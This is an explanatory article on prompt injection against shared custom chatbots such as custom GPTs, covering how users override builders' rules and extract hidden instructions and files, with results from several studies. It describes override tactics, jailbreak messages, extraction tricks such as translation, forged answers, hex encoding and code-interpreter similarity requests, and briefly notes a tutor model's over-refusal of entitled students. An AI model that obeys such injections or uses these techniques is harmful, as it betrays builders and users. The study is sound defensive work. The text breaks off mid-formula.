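# Prompt injection against custom chatbots that are shared with other people

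## What a shareable custom chatbot is and what prompt injection does to it

A custom chatbot is a platform's general model that someone has configured with instructions, files or tools and can share with other people. Making one takes no programming. The best-known kind is the custom GPT, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2023. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the ones it should follow. Attackers usually send it to a custom chatbot as an ordinary chat message. They may want the chatbot to do something its maker ruled out, or want a copy of its instructions and files.

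Such a chatbot involves three parties. The platform, such as OpenAI, hosts it and supplies the model. The builder is the person or organisation that configures it, and the user is anyone who chats with it. Builders cannot view individual conversations with their GPTs, according to OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT*. A builder therefore writes rules in advance for users they may never meet, and does not see how well those rules work.

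A former chemistry examiner might build an exam tutor and charge students for access. The examiner instructs the tutor to set a practice question, mark the student's answer, give two hints before any solution, and refuse to write coursework. The examiner also attaches a private marking guide, developed over years, that lists the points that earn marks and the mistakes that lose them. Students pay for the judgement in that guide, and the examiner does not want any of them to get a copy.

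### The parts a builder supplies

According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, the instructions apply to every conversation and set out what the chatbot should do, how it should respond and what it should avoid. Knowledge files are documents the chatbot can consult. A custom GPT can have up to 20 of them, each up to 512 MB. OpenAI advises builders to put rules in the instructions and reference material in the files, as the examiner has done.

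Capabilities are built-in tools that the builder switches on, such as web search, image generation and the code interpreter, which lets the chatbot run code and handle files in an isolated computer. A custom GPT can also reach outside services through either apps or actions, but OpenAI does not allow both in the same GPT. Apps work through services that the user has connected. Actions call an external API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) that the builder has defined. For example, the exam tutor might have an action that records each student's scores in the examiner's own database.

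None of this involves training a new model. In *Exploring GPTs*, written a week after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reported a first impression of "ChatGPT in a trench coat", meaning the standard GPT-4 model with some ready-written prompts around it. Willison had by then begun to see more in the combination of features, but the description of the model still holds. The builder changes the text and tools around the model but not its weights, the numbers set by training. An attacker can therefore try to read or bypass whatever makes the exam tutor different from plain ChatGPT. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) treats the instructions (which it calls the "expert prompt"), the tools and the knowledge files as separate targets.

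### Custom GPTs and their relatives, 2023 to 2026

The question-and-answer company Quora launched its chatbot platform Poe in February 2023, before OpenAI introduced custom GPTs. According to PYMNTS, Quora announced that October that it would pay bot creators. A Poe "prompt bot" is built much like a custom GPT. The builder picks a base model, writes a prompt and can add a knowledge base. The builder also decides whether the public can see the prompt, according to Poe's *How to create a prompt bot*.

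Custom GPTs followed on 6 November 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) presented them as something anyone could build for private use, for a company or for everyone. In January 2024, the company opened the GPT Store, a public catalogue with categories and a leaderboard. By then users had made over 3 million custom GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. To appear in the store, a builder had to make the GPT public and verify a name or website. OpenAI also set up human and automated review to check GPTs against its usage policies, but this review was designed to protect users from harmful GPTs and did little to protect builders from hostile users.

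Google launched Gems, custom versions of its Gemini chatbot, in 2024 and added sharing in September 2025, using the same system as Google Drive file sharing. 9to5Google's *Google now lets you share Gemini Gems* (2025) noted that the recipient's menu included an option to make a copy. An attacker has much less to extract from a Gem that recipients can copy. In Agent Builder, part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an employee describes an agent in plain language and Copilot drafts its name, description and instructions. According to Topedia's *Copilot Agent Builder supports multiple agent owners and a redesigned sharing experience*, colleagues can receive the agent as editors or as chat users, and an owner can publish it to the whole company through an agent store unless an administrator forbids it.

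As of December 2026, the two largest consumer products of this kind are being retired. OpenAI no longer lets personal accounts create new GPTs and plans to replace custom GPTs with plugins on all ChatGPT plans. The standard retirement date for Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026. Google made Gems on personal accounts read-only on 17 November and will remove them on 17 December (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire*). Company accounts keep their Gems until at least March 2027 and education accounts until June.

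Google's replacement is the skill, a reusable package of instructions that now also accepts attached files and can be shared. A builder's text therefore still ends up in a stranger's conversation, but a Gemini user can now combine several skills in a single chat, so the chat may contain instructions from several builders.

### One message on its way through the system

Suppose a student pastes in an answer to question 4 and asks how many marks it would earn. The details differ between platforms, but the steps are roughly as follows.

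1. The platform assembles the system prompt, meaning all the text that precedes the user's first message. It contains the platform's own text, such as general rules and descriptions of the available tools, and then the builder's instructions.
2. Software searches the knowledge files for passages that bear on the message. Poe's prompt bots do this for each user message. Here the search returns the part of the marking guide that deals with question 4.
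3. The platform joins the system prompt, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages and the student's message into one text, with markers that show where each speaker's part begins and ends.
4. A program cuts that text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number.
5. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the system picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. If the output is a request to use a tool, the platform runs the tool and adds the result to the same sequence.

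The model's input is a single string, S = P + B + K + U, where P is the platform's text, B is the builder's instructions, K is the retrieved passages and U is the user's message. The model produces each token y<sub>t</sub> of the answer with probability p(y<sub>t</sub> | S, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>). This expression has no term for the builder's authority. A rule in B and a demand in U are both parts of S, and both change the probabilities.

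Well-written database programs prevent the equivalent problem by sending commands separately from the user's data, so that nothing a visitor types into a form can become a command. A language model receives the builder's instructions and the user's text in the same input, and any part of that input can steer the output. This is why the model can follow instructions written in ordinary language, and also why a user's text can compete with the builder's.

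Developers train models to give the system prompt more authority than the user's text. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) attributes successful injections to models' inability to follow this ranking perfectly. Because the behavior is learned, it can fail on unusual input.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models internally represent injected text as the role it imitates, and that the text gains that role's privileges. The researchers measured this with probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. In ordinary chat data, role markers and style always go together, since text marked as the user's looks like questions and text marked as the model's own reasoning sounds like analysis. To separate the two, the researchers took web text that contained no instructions, wrapped identical passages in each of five role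 markers, and trained the probes to tell which marker surrounded a passage. Because the wording never varied, the probes could only pick up the effect of the markers. If this is right, stripping forged markers out of a user's message cannot be enough, because an attacker can get some of the same effect by imitating a role's writing style.

The exam tutor needs the relevant passage of the guide to mark question 4, so that passage is in the same sequence as what the student typed, a few hundred tokens away. If the examiner adds a rule against showing the guide, that rule is also text in the sequence.

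### Override, extraction and their neighbours

Prompt injection can be defined more exactly in terms of tasks. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* calls the original task t<sub>o</sub> and the injected task t<sub>i</sub>, and counts an injection as successful when the model completes t<sub>i</sub> instead of t<sub>o</sub>. Either task can be anything. For the tutor, t<sub>o</sub> is marking chemistry answers under the examiner's rules.

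If t<sub>i</sub> is to write the student's coursework, the attack is an override, because the chatbot acts against the builder's instructions. If t<sub>i</sub> is to print those instructions or the marking guide, the attack is an extraction. Research papers mostly use other names for these attacks. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) follows a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro in dividing injections into "goal hijacking" and "prompt leaking". Prompt leaking covers only the system prompt, while extraction from a custom chatbot can also expose its files.

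In the formal scheme, the two attacks differ only in the content of t<sub>i</sub>, but *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) observes that researchers tend to study them separately. An override spoils one conversation, usually the attacker's own, while an extraction gives the attacker text to keep. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) likens the prompt's role in a custom GPT to that of code in software. Someone can also copy a chatbot without injection through "prompt stealing", which involves asking it normal questions and reconstructing plausible instructions from the answers. The result imitates the tutor's manner but does not reproduce the examiner's actual wording.

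The injections described so far are direct, meaning that the hostile text comes from the user. In an indirect injection, it comes from material the chatbot processes, such as a web page or an email. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studied instructions planted in real web pages. Most were meant to disrupt automated processing or keep AI systems from reusing the content, and a smaller number were meant to manipulate or probe AI agents. The wording was seldom subtle, and was usually just meant to replace the model's current task with another. A custom chatbot with web search can retrieve such pages. The victim is then often the user, who only asked a question, whereas a direct injection is normally aimed at the builder.

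Jailbreaking is harder to separate from injection, because papers define the two differently. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), which reports on a worldwide prompt-hacking competition, defines injection as overriding the original instructions with special user input, and jailbreaking as getting a model to do or say unintended things through prompting. The second definition covers almost everything in the first. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a jailbreak as a malicious request disguised as a harmless one, and an injection as user input disguised as a system-level instruction.

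With custom chatbots, it is more useful to ask whose rule the attacker is trying to break. If a student coaxes the tutor into explaining how to make a nerve agent, that is a jailbreak, because it breaks the platform's rules, which would apply just as much in plain ChatGPT. The examiner's instructions have little to do with it. A student who gets the tutor to write an essay has broken only the examiner's rule, since plain ChatGPT might well have helped. The same trick, such as role-play, can be used for both.

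### What the attacker can and cannot do

Most studies of custom chatbots assume that the attacker is an ordinary user who has no access to the platform's servers but can send many messages and adapt each one to the last reply. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023), the first large test, used this kind of attacker. The attacker first gathers information about the target GPT, such as its description, the format of its connections to outside services, and the names and sizes of its files. The attacker then tries to extract the system prompt and, if the GPT has files, those as well.

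This leaves out anyone who breaks into the platform itself, as well as dishonest builders who set up a chatbot to harm the people who use it. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) credits Antebi and colleagues with demonstrating three versions of the second threat, including information theft. In those attacks the builder targets the users, so the defences have to protect users from the builder.

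Several ordinary features of custom GPTs help even this modest attacker. Each conversation starts without memory of earlier ones, so a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder. Users can switch models if their account offers a choice, so an attacker can look for the most vulnerable one. When OpenAI retires a model, it moves the GPTs that use it to a similar current model, so the builder's tests go out of date.

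Repetition matters most. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. At a 2% success rate, an attacker would have about an 87% chance of getting past a tutor at least once in a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one who keeps repeating a message that the model reliably refuses will succeed less often. An extraction needs only one complete success. The examiner cannot see the conversations, so they would not know about the failed attempts before it; only the platform could notice them.

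## How a user's message overrides the builder's instructions

The exam tutor's instructions require it to give two hints before any solution. A student who wants the solution immediately cannot delete that rule, but can write a message that makes the chatbot more likely to respond with a full solution than with a hint.

Builders' rules are often easier to override than the platform's, because they mostly forbid things that are harmless elsewhere. Developers train general models to refuse requests for bomb recipes, but not for worked chemistry answers. In *SHAPE*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well tutors built on such models withhold answers. Their prompt listed what a simulated student knew and forbade direct answers unless the student had mastered every concept the problem needed. They ran 200 student-problem pairs in linear algebra three times each and counted how often the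 tutor withheld an answer when it should have. Encoding the request, a trick that general safety training already covers, had little effect. Messages that set the model's training to be helpful against the tutor's rule were much more effective.

### Five kinds of override

In a direct contradiction, the student tells the tutor to drop its earlier rules and often adds new ones, such as not asking questions or giving partial steps. The input then contains two incompatible sets of rules, and the student's is the more recent. In *SHAPE*, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of correctly withholding answers fell from 94% to 32% with this kind of message, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 99% to 17%. GPT-5's fell only from 91% to 90%. The student can also override the tutor's rule without mentioning it, for example by forbidding clarifying questions, which leaves the tutor little to do but answer. When messages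 only restricted the form of the reply in this way, Claude Opus 4.5 withheld the answer in just 6% of cases.

In a role-play attack, the user leaves the builder's rule in place but asks the chatbot to play a character to whom the rule no longer seems to apply. The student might tell the tutor with the two-hint rule, for example, to act as a machine that checks answers. The role-play message in *SHAPE* gave the model a new name and the single job of printing final answers, and threatened to deduct points for every word of explanation. GPT-5 withheld the answer in 74% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 24% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4%.

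That message also posed as an official notice and said that its sender taught mathematics, so its success cannot be attributed to role-play alone. Claims of authority can work because the tutor cannot check who is typing. If the examiner has written that teachers may see full solutions, a student can claim to be a teacher. A claim alone seems less effective than a whole invented scene. When simulated students only pretended to have mastered the material, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 94% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's hardly changed. Attackers can also imitate the format of a higher-ranking message. This is consistent with *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, which found that text gains the privileges of the role it resembles. The attacks in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI study (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), included fake system messages.

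A student can get a tutoring chatbot to abandon its instructions gradually, without making any single outrageous request. The student asks for a hint, then the formula, then the first line of working, then a correction to the second. After several turns, the conversation contains a series of replies that each gave away a little more, and the next reply tends to continue the pattern. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) reports this happening in programming exercises. Tutors began with guided reasoning, then gave an outline of the program, then fragments of code, and finally joined the fragments into a complete solution.

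The main experiment used 240 mathematics word problems. Each tutor had the correct answer and an instruction not to reveal it. The most effective of six kinds of pressure was an invented context in which giving the answer seemed educationally necessary. It worked in 74% of conversations on average, after about five turns. Emotional pressure worked in 47%, after about ten. These averages come from fairly small open models, three of them trained specifically for tutoring. One of the three, TutorRL-7B, took more turns to leak the answer than the model it was based on but leaked it just as often.

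The result also depends heavily on the attacker. When the researchers only prompted a language model to play a cheating student, it often solved the exercise itself, and one 32-billion-parameter tutor leaked the answer in only 4% of conversations. An attacker they had fine-tuned for the job got the answer from the same tutor in 70%. The fine-tuned attacker succeeded against GPT-5 in 4.58% of cases, although GPT-5 sometimes gave very generous hints, such as a narrow range of whole numbers containing the answer. GPT-5 did much worse in *SHAPE*, perhaps because the rule there had an exception for students who had mastered the material, and the role-play message claimed to come from one of them. People who adapt their attacks are even harder to resist. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5-Mini kept a secret answer in 96–97% of cases in an internal tutoring test, but upheld the higher-ranking instructions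 in only 63.8% of cases against human testers who adapted.

In the fifth kind, the student uploads a worksheet that contains instructions to the tutor and asks for help with it. The tutor receives these instructions as material to work on, so the examiner's rules about what students may ask for do not obviously cover them. The student may have written the instructions, or may have received the worksheet from someone else without knowing they were there.

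### What the builder loses

The limit on topic is usually the first instruction that users override, and often the least harmful to lose. If a tutor chatbot writes one off-topic history essay, it does little damage to the examiner who built it. Safety rules matter more. The examiner may have told the tutor never to suggest quantities for experiments at home, and a student who persuades it to ignore that rule can get hurt.

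If the platform counts usage against the student's own subscription, the off-topic essay costs the examiner nothing. But a builder who pays for the model by the token, or who runs a paid service that the chatbot calls through an action, pays for every diverted request.

When a chatbot is connected to tools, a user who overrides its instructions can affect more than the conversation. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that excessive privileges, such as write access to a database, turn the model into "a high-speed conduit for harm". If the exam tutor has an action that records scores, a student might persuade it to record full marks for work that was never done. In company workspaces, owners can restrict actions to approved domains, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. That would stop the tutor from sending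 scores to a stranger's server, but it could still send false scores to the examiner's approved server.

### Seven messages to thousands of custom GPTs

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) used a script to test published chatbots in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. They drew a random sample of 16,717 chatbots, roughly 5%, from Beetrove, a dataset of 349,000 custom GPTs collected from the GPT Store. They could no longer reach 1,813 of them, which left 14,904.

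The attack results cover far fewer GPTs than the full sample. The counts by category add up to 4,648, and the published overall rates are correct only with that number as the denominator. The researchers tested all 4,248 GPTs in the seven named categories, but only 200 of those with no category and 200 of those in "Other", although these two groups made up most of the sample.

The script sent each chatbot fixed messages, one for each of seven tests:

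- Extraction: a request to repeat the builder's instructions.
- Role-play: a request for explosive-making steps inside a nostalgic family story.
- Reverse psychology: a question about which software piracy sites to avoid.
- "Do Everything Now" (DEN): an invitation to adopt a persona without limits.
- Phishing: a plain request for a fake security alert from a bank.
- Social engineering: a plain request for a message that lures an employee to a false login page.
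- Malware: a request for a program that records keystrokes, framed as dialogue in a play.

The researchers scored each reply as vulnerable (1) or not vulnerable (0), and gave no rubric for borderline cases. The table shows the percentage of GPTs they scored as vulnerable.

| Category (GPTs tested) | Extraction | Role-play | Reverse psychology | DEN | Phishing | Social engineering | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
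| Lifestyle (947) | 92 | 96 | 37 | 2 | 87 | 82 | 69 |
| Education (913) | 93 | 96 | 54 | 2 | 91 | 91 | 64 |
| Productivity (769) | 94 | 96 | 57 | 5 | 90 | 94 | 69 |
| Research & Analysis (578) | 93 | 97 | 51 | 5 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Writing (465) | 92 | 97 | 60 | 13 | 97 | 69 | 54 |
| Programming (384) | 95 | 99 | 57 | 11 | 96 | 55 | 88 |
| Image generation (192) | 89 | 91 | 48 | 19 | 92 | 64 | 39 |
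| All, including "Other" and uncategorised (4,648) | 93 | 97 | 51 | 6 | 91 | 80 | 69 |

In the named categories, 20 GPTs resisted all seven messages and 105 failed every test. Another 1,332, or 31.36%, failed six. (The paper's introduction gives this last figure as the share that failed all seven, but its own counts show otherwise.)

Ogundoyin and colleagues scored the popularity of GPTs using conversation counts, ratings and reviews, then divided each category into a top 35%, a middle 30% and a bottom 35%. The lower tiers did somewhat worse. For instance, 69% of the least popular Writing GPTs failed the reverse-psychology test, compared with 60% of all Writing GPTs. But these differences are small beside the overall failure rates. Phishing worked on more than 90% of GPTs at every level of popularity, and all of the most popular Productivity GPTs failed the social-engineering test. A student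 choosing a tutor by its rating would therefore learn almost nothing about how vulnerable it is to these attacks.

### What one successful reply proves

Most of these tests measure jailbreaks rather than overrides, because requests for explosives, malware and phishing break the platform's own rules. The phishing and social-engineering messages contained no trick. No test was designed to check whether a chatbot keeps to its topic, although an exam tutor that writes a fake bank email is clearly off topic.

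The scoring also treats very different replies alike. The DEN message asks for a set confirmation phrase, so a chatbot could fail by repeating the phrase without producing anything harmful. A list of piracy sites to avoid might be ordinary security advice. A reply to the role-play message could score 1 whether it contained working instructions or a vague story about a chemist. Even a competent phishing email adds little to what a scammer could already write.

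A score of 0 also proves less than it seems to, since a real attacker would rephrase and try again. Ogundoyin and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they sampled only part of the store, but a random sample can err in either direction. Their use of fixed messages is a better reason to think that a persistent user could get past more of these chatbots. The study therefore probably overstates the harm in a typical success and understates how many chatbots are vulnerable to repeated attempts.

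A useful test of a tutoring chatbot has to count wrongful refusals as well as leaks, because a tutor that refuses too often can still get a perfect score on leaks. In *SHAPE*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite withheld the answer every time it should have when there was no attack, but it also withheld the answer from 82% of the students who were entitled to it.

### Attack paths through tools and files

*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* examines what an attacker can make a custom GPT do with its tools. It covers the chat history as well as the instructions, tools and knowledge files. An attacker can write to the chat history because it contains typed messages and whatever a tool or file returns.

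The researchers defined five attack paths. In two, the attacker tries to make the chatbot disclose information, either by asking in the chat or by planting the request in outside content that the chatbot opens. A basic request for the instructions worked on about 80% of the store's top-ranked GPTs. In the other three, the attacker tries to make the chatbot misuse its tools by typing the request, placing it in another application that the chatbot can read, or putting it in an uploaded file.

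For each of three built-in tools, the researchers chose an outcome that OpenAI's restrictions forbid. The image generator had to produce a violent picture, the code interpreter had to list the top-level folders of the computer it ran on, and web search had to find and summarise an erotic story. They tried each attack three times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once.

The raw results, in which files look far more dangerous than typed messages, come from an uneven comparison. The researchers tried files on all the GPTs but tried reworded messages only on those that had refused the plain request. To correct for this, the fourth column below adds the successes of the best single rewording to those of the plain request.

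| Tool | GPTs tested | Plain request | Plain request, then best rewording | Text in another application | Uploaded file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | 48 | 33% | 69% | 92% | 96% |
| Code interpreter | 40 | 38% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Web search | 65 | 48% | 100% | 89% | 94% |

On this fairer comparison, files have a clear advantage only with the image generator, though the typed attack gets up to six tries instead of three. The best rewordings encoded the request as hexadecimal numbers or demanded a reply in a fixed structure. Well-known persona prompts such as "Do Anything Now" never worked. Encoding did well here but badly in *SHAPE*, perhaps because the forbidden requests in this study contained words that might trigger a refusal, which encoding hides. A linear-algebra problem has no such words.

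In the attack the study calls "knowledge poisoning", the researchers uploaded a document containing a forbidden request and told the chatbot to follow it. Users cannot change the builder's own documents, but the researchers found that files uploaded in a chat are stored in the same folder as the builder's knowledge files, so they treated both as knowledge. The attack shows that a user can get a request past the chatbot's refusals by putting it in a file. The test did not measure how often a tutoring chatbot would obey instructions hidden in a stranger's worksheet, because a student would ask for help with the questions rather than tell the chatbot to obey the document.

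The outcomes were also fairly mild, since listing folders on an isolated computer hurts nobody by itself. None of the misuse tests involved an action, so they don't measure how often a student could get a false score into the examiner's database, the kind of misuse that would worry the examiner most.

### Weaknesses from the model and weaknesses from the builder

Ogundoyin and colleagues also sent their seven messages to eight models in plain ChatGPT. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 failed only the role-play test. GPT-4 failed role-play, DEN and malware, and GPT-4o-mini failed role-play and malware. The four reasoning models (o1, o1-Pro and two versions of o3-mini) failed only reverse psychology. None of the eight wrote the phishing email, while 91% of custom GPTs did. Custom GPTs appear to inherit their weakness to role-play from the model, and customisation appears to add the weakness to phishing.

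There are several reasons to doubt that inference. The study reports a single result for each model on each test. The extraction message is a request for text that begins with the standard opening of a custom GPT's instructions, and plain ChatGPT has no builder's instructions to reveal. The researchers also had to ask the chatbots which model they ran on, and they asked only the 21 that had resisted every attack and the 114 that had resisted none. Chatbots can be wrong about this. Those that answered named GPT-4 or, in most cases, GPT-4-turbo, which was not among the eight models compared.

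The differences between categories are better evidence that customisation matters. The same social-engineering message worked on 94% of Productivity GPTs and 55% of Programming GPTs, while the malware message worked on 69% and 88% respectively. If the GPTs ran on the same one or two models, gaps that large across hundreds of chatbots most likely come from what the builders added. The gaps do not show that customisation always weakens a model, because an image generator that declines to write malware may be refusing only because the request is off-topic.

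Some weaknesses exist only because a chatbot has been customised. Plain ChatGPT, for example, has no two-hint rule to break and no access to the examiner's database. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* suggests that a builder's instructions can also partly disrupt the platform's own safeguards on tools, but it did not test this separately. How firmly the model keeps to the builder's purpose when the user has a different one again depends on its training, and *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) found that current models perform unsatisfactorily when two goals conflict.

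The failure rates measured in both field studies may no longer hold, because the models running these chatbots have since changed. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* lists GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as the models custom GPTs used at the time. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire all three from ChatGPT on 13 February, although business and education customers kept GPT-4o in custom GPTs until 3 April. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the replacements are the closest equivalents in the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 families.

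## How the builder's instructions are extracted from published chatbots

The examiner's instructions are already in the model's input, so an attacker who wants them has to get the model to copy them out. A developer could not simply remove the model's ability to copy text, because the tutor needs it for ordinary tasks such as repeating question 4 accurately.

### Why a model can repeat its instructions

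Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, looked for signs of this copying inside language models. These models use attention, a mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. A model with 7 billion parameters has about a thousand attention "heads", each with its own pattern of weights. For each head, the researchers calculated a score:

α = (a<sub>1</sub> × a<sub>2</sub> × … × a<sub>N</sub>)<sup>1/N</sup>

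N is the number of tokens in the instructions, and a<sub>t</sub> is the attention weight between instruction token t and the matching output token. A single weight near zero lowers the whole score, so a head scores high only if it tracks the instructions token by token from start to finish.

In three exact extractions, 8 to 10 heads had unusually high scores, and they were largely the same heads for different instructions. Three failed extractions showed no such pattern. The researchers suggest that models learn to copy in this way during their original training and that certain requests activate the ability. However, six cases is a small sample, and the failed extractions scored low partly because their outputs contained no copy to match. The researchers proposed disabling the heads but did not try it.

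Longer instructions are harder to copy completely, but an attacker is more likely to get part of them. When Liang and colleagues tested the open model Llama-2 7B on prompts averaging 663 tokens, at least 12 consecutive tokens leaked almost every time. Definitions of outside services, written in a rigid computer format, leaked in full more often than ordinary prose of similar length.

Custom GPTs also have a weakness of their own, because OpenAI's standard construction process starts each one's instructions with the same sentence, which tells the model that it is a GPT. An attacker knows the first words of the hidden text and can ask for everything from that point on.

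### Four kinds of request

The simplest method is to ask the chatbot what its instructions are. The main drawback is that the chatbot may paraphrase them, so attackers usually ask for the exact wording. They may also ask it to put a marker at the end, which helps them see whether the text is complete.

An attacker can also ask for a summary or translation of the instructions. For a summary, the attacker can ask the tutor what it does and how, or ask for help writing instructions for an identical tutor. The reply may contain the two-hint rule without any of the examiner's wording. A translation stays closer to the original, but a filter that searches replies for the English text will miss it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, obtained what appeared to be the system prompt of Microsoft's Bing Chat by asking for it in Japanese. The same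 request in English failed, probably because of such a filter.

Other attackers give the chatbot a text whose likely continuation is its instructions. They write the beginning of a compliant answer, or forge an earlier exchange in which the chatbot agreed to help. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* reports tests of this approach on the top-ranked GPTs that had refused a basic request. Its percentages correspond to 19 chatbots. A forged answer worked on 4 of them, and a long series of invented compliant answers worked on 16. Disguising the request in hexadecimal code, a separate method, worked on 12.

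Finally, an attacker can use the code interpreter, for example by asking the chatbot to calculate how similar its instructions are to another sentence. To do this, the chatbot has to copy the instructions into a program, where the attacker may be able to read them. A rule against revealing the instructions may not stop this, because the attacker has asked only for a similarity score.

### The first large test, November 2023

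*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* tested 16 GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 by other builders, sampled from an online directory.

The researchers first scanned each chatbot for details of its actions and files. The chatbot's public page did not display these, but one of OpenAI's interfaces returned them. The researchers reported this to OpenAI, and by the time they published, direct queries no longer returned the sensitive details.

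The researchers chose which request to send based on whether the scan showed that the GPT had files and whether its code interpreter was on. They then checked the reply for the information they wanted. Because replies to the same message vary, they allowed up to three attempts.

| Custom GPTs | Tested | Instructions extracted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without code interpreter | 96 | 90 | 93.8% |
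| With code interpreter | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| All | 216 | 210 | 97.2% |

All six failures were among the GPTs without a code interpreter. If the failures had fallen at random among all 216 GPTs, the chance of this would have been about 0.7%, so the difference between the groups is probably real. But the code interpreter may not have caused it, because the researchers used different requests for the two groups, and builders who switch the tool on may also write different instructions.

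The researchers thought defensive wording might explain the failures. In the two refusals they printed, one GPT replied only "Error" and another asked for a valid description of a social media post. The first builder may have prescribed a fixed reply to questions about the instructions, and the second may have told the chatbot to respond only to its intended kind of input. Nobody recovered either chatbot's instructions, so these explanations are unconfirmed.

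Some replies contained only the standard opening that OpenAI supplies and stopped where the builder's own instructions should have begun. These replies were useless, but a script that searched only for the opening would have counted them as successes. Another attempt could produce the missing instructions.

### Ten thousand GPTs in three stages

*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* reports a much larger test, run between July and October 2024. The researchers took a list of 100,000 GPTs from a third-party directory and grouped them by whether they had more than 1,000 conversations, 100 to 1,000, or fewer than 100. They sampled 10,000 GPTs from these groups and attacked each one in stages, trying the next stage only if the previous one failed.

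In the first stage, the researchers asked openly for the exact instructions. This worked on 9,515 GPTs. In the second, they disguised the request as another task, such as checking spelling, calculating a similarity score or translating. Automated requests of this kind worked on 161 of the remaining 485. The researchers then rewrote the requests by hand, using the chatbots' earlier replies as a guide, and got instructions from another 217. Some GPTs that refused a direct request revealed their instructions when the conversation had started with an unrelated task.

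The first two stages together recovered instructions from 9,893 GPTs, or about 99% (the paper gives 98.8%). For the remaining 107, the researchers settled for reconstructing the instructions. They asked each chatbot what it did and how, then posed as a student who wanted help writing instructions for a chatbot with the same features. They judged 54 of these reconstructions good enough.

The study also counted 2,157 GPTs whose builders had tried to protect the instructions. Open requests worked on 77.5% of them, and the first two stages together worked on 95%. Only 2.5% revealed nothing. The published percentages add up only if all 485 GPTs that resisted the first stage count as protected, including 107 whose instructions nobody had read. Their protection is inferred from their refusals. By the same arithmetic, every GPT without protective wording revealed its instructions in response to an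 open request, so the wording probably made some difference.

### How the researchers checked the text

The script in the 2024 test accepted any reply that contained OpenAI's standard opening and stopped after ten tries. This check alone could not distinguish complete instructions from the truncated replies of 2023, so the researchers added other checks.

For 500 randomly chosen GPTs from the first stage, the researchers extracted the instructions three times with different requests and compared the results. They measured Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured the longest sequence of tokens that both texts contained in the same order, and the similarity of meaning. About 80% of the instructions scored above 0.9 on all three measures. Most of the others scored lower because some extractions also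 included OpenAI's own text about its tools.

The researchers used the instructions they had obtained by hand to build copies of 50 GPTs. They asked each original and its copy the sample questions from the original's welcome page. The answers had an average similarity in meaning of 0.814. Two answers from the same original scored 0.825, which is a sensible baseline because even a perfect copy would not answer identically every time.

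However, the copies also had the originals' public names and descriptions. With almost any instructions, a chatbot called "Chemistry Exam Tutor" will give a reasonable answer to a chemistry question. The test needed a third chatbot, built from the name and description alone, to show how much the extracted text contributed.

The 54 reconstructions passed a looser test. The researchers kept a reconstruction if its answers were about as close in meaning to the original's answers as the original's answers were to each other. As with prompt stealing, a reconstruction may therefore work like the original without containing the builder's actual wording.

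### The problem of proof

An outsider rarely has the original instructions to compare with the extracted text. A language model can invent plausible instructions for almost any chatbot, so a plausible reply is weak evidence that the text is real. Researchers therefore usually check whether several extraction attempts agree.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested this method on prompts they already knew. They sent up to 105 different requests for each prompt and trained a small model to estimate how much of the prompt each reply contained, based on how well the replies agreed. They counted a reply as an approximate match if it reproduced at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in order. When the small model was at least 90% confident, it was right more than 90% of the time for most of the language models they examined. On average, they extracted approximate matches for 86% of the prompts given to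 GPT-4, and matched every sentence exactly for 63%.

This is good evidence that agreement between repeated attempts can confirm an extraction, but those prompts carried no instruction to keep them secret. A builder can make a chatbot give the same false answer every time. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that 17 popular GPTs all responded to extraction with the same line, which said only that the chatbot was a GPT named GPT, so repeated attempts would have agreed perfectly without revealing the real instructions.

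The value of agreement can be written as

odds that the text is real, given agreement = prior odds × P(agreement | real) / P(agreement | invented)

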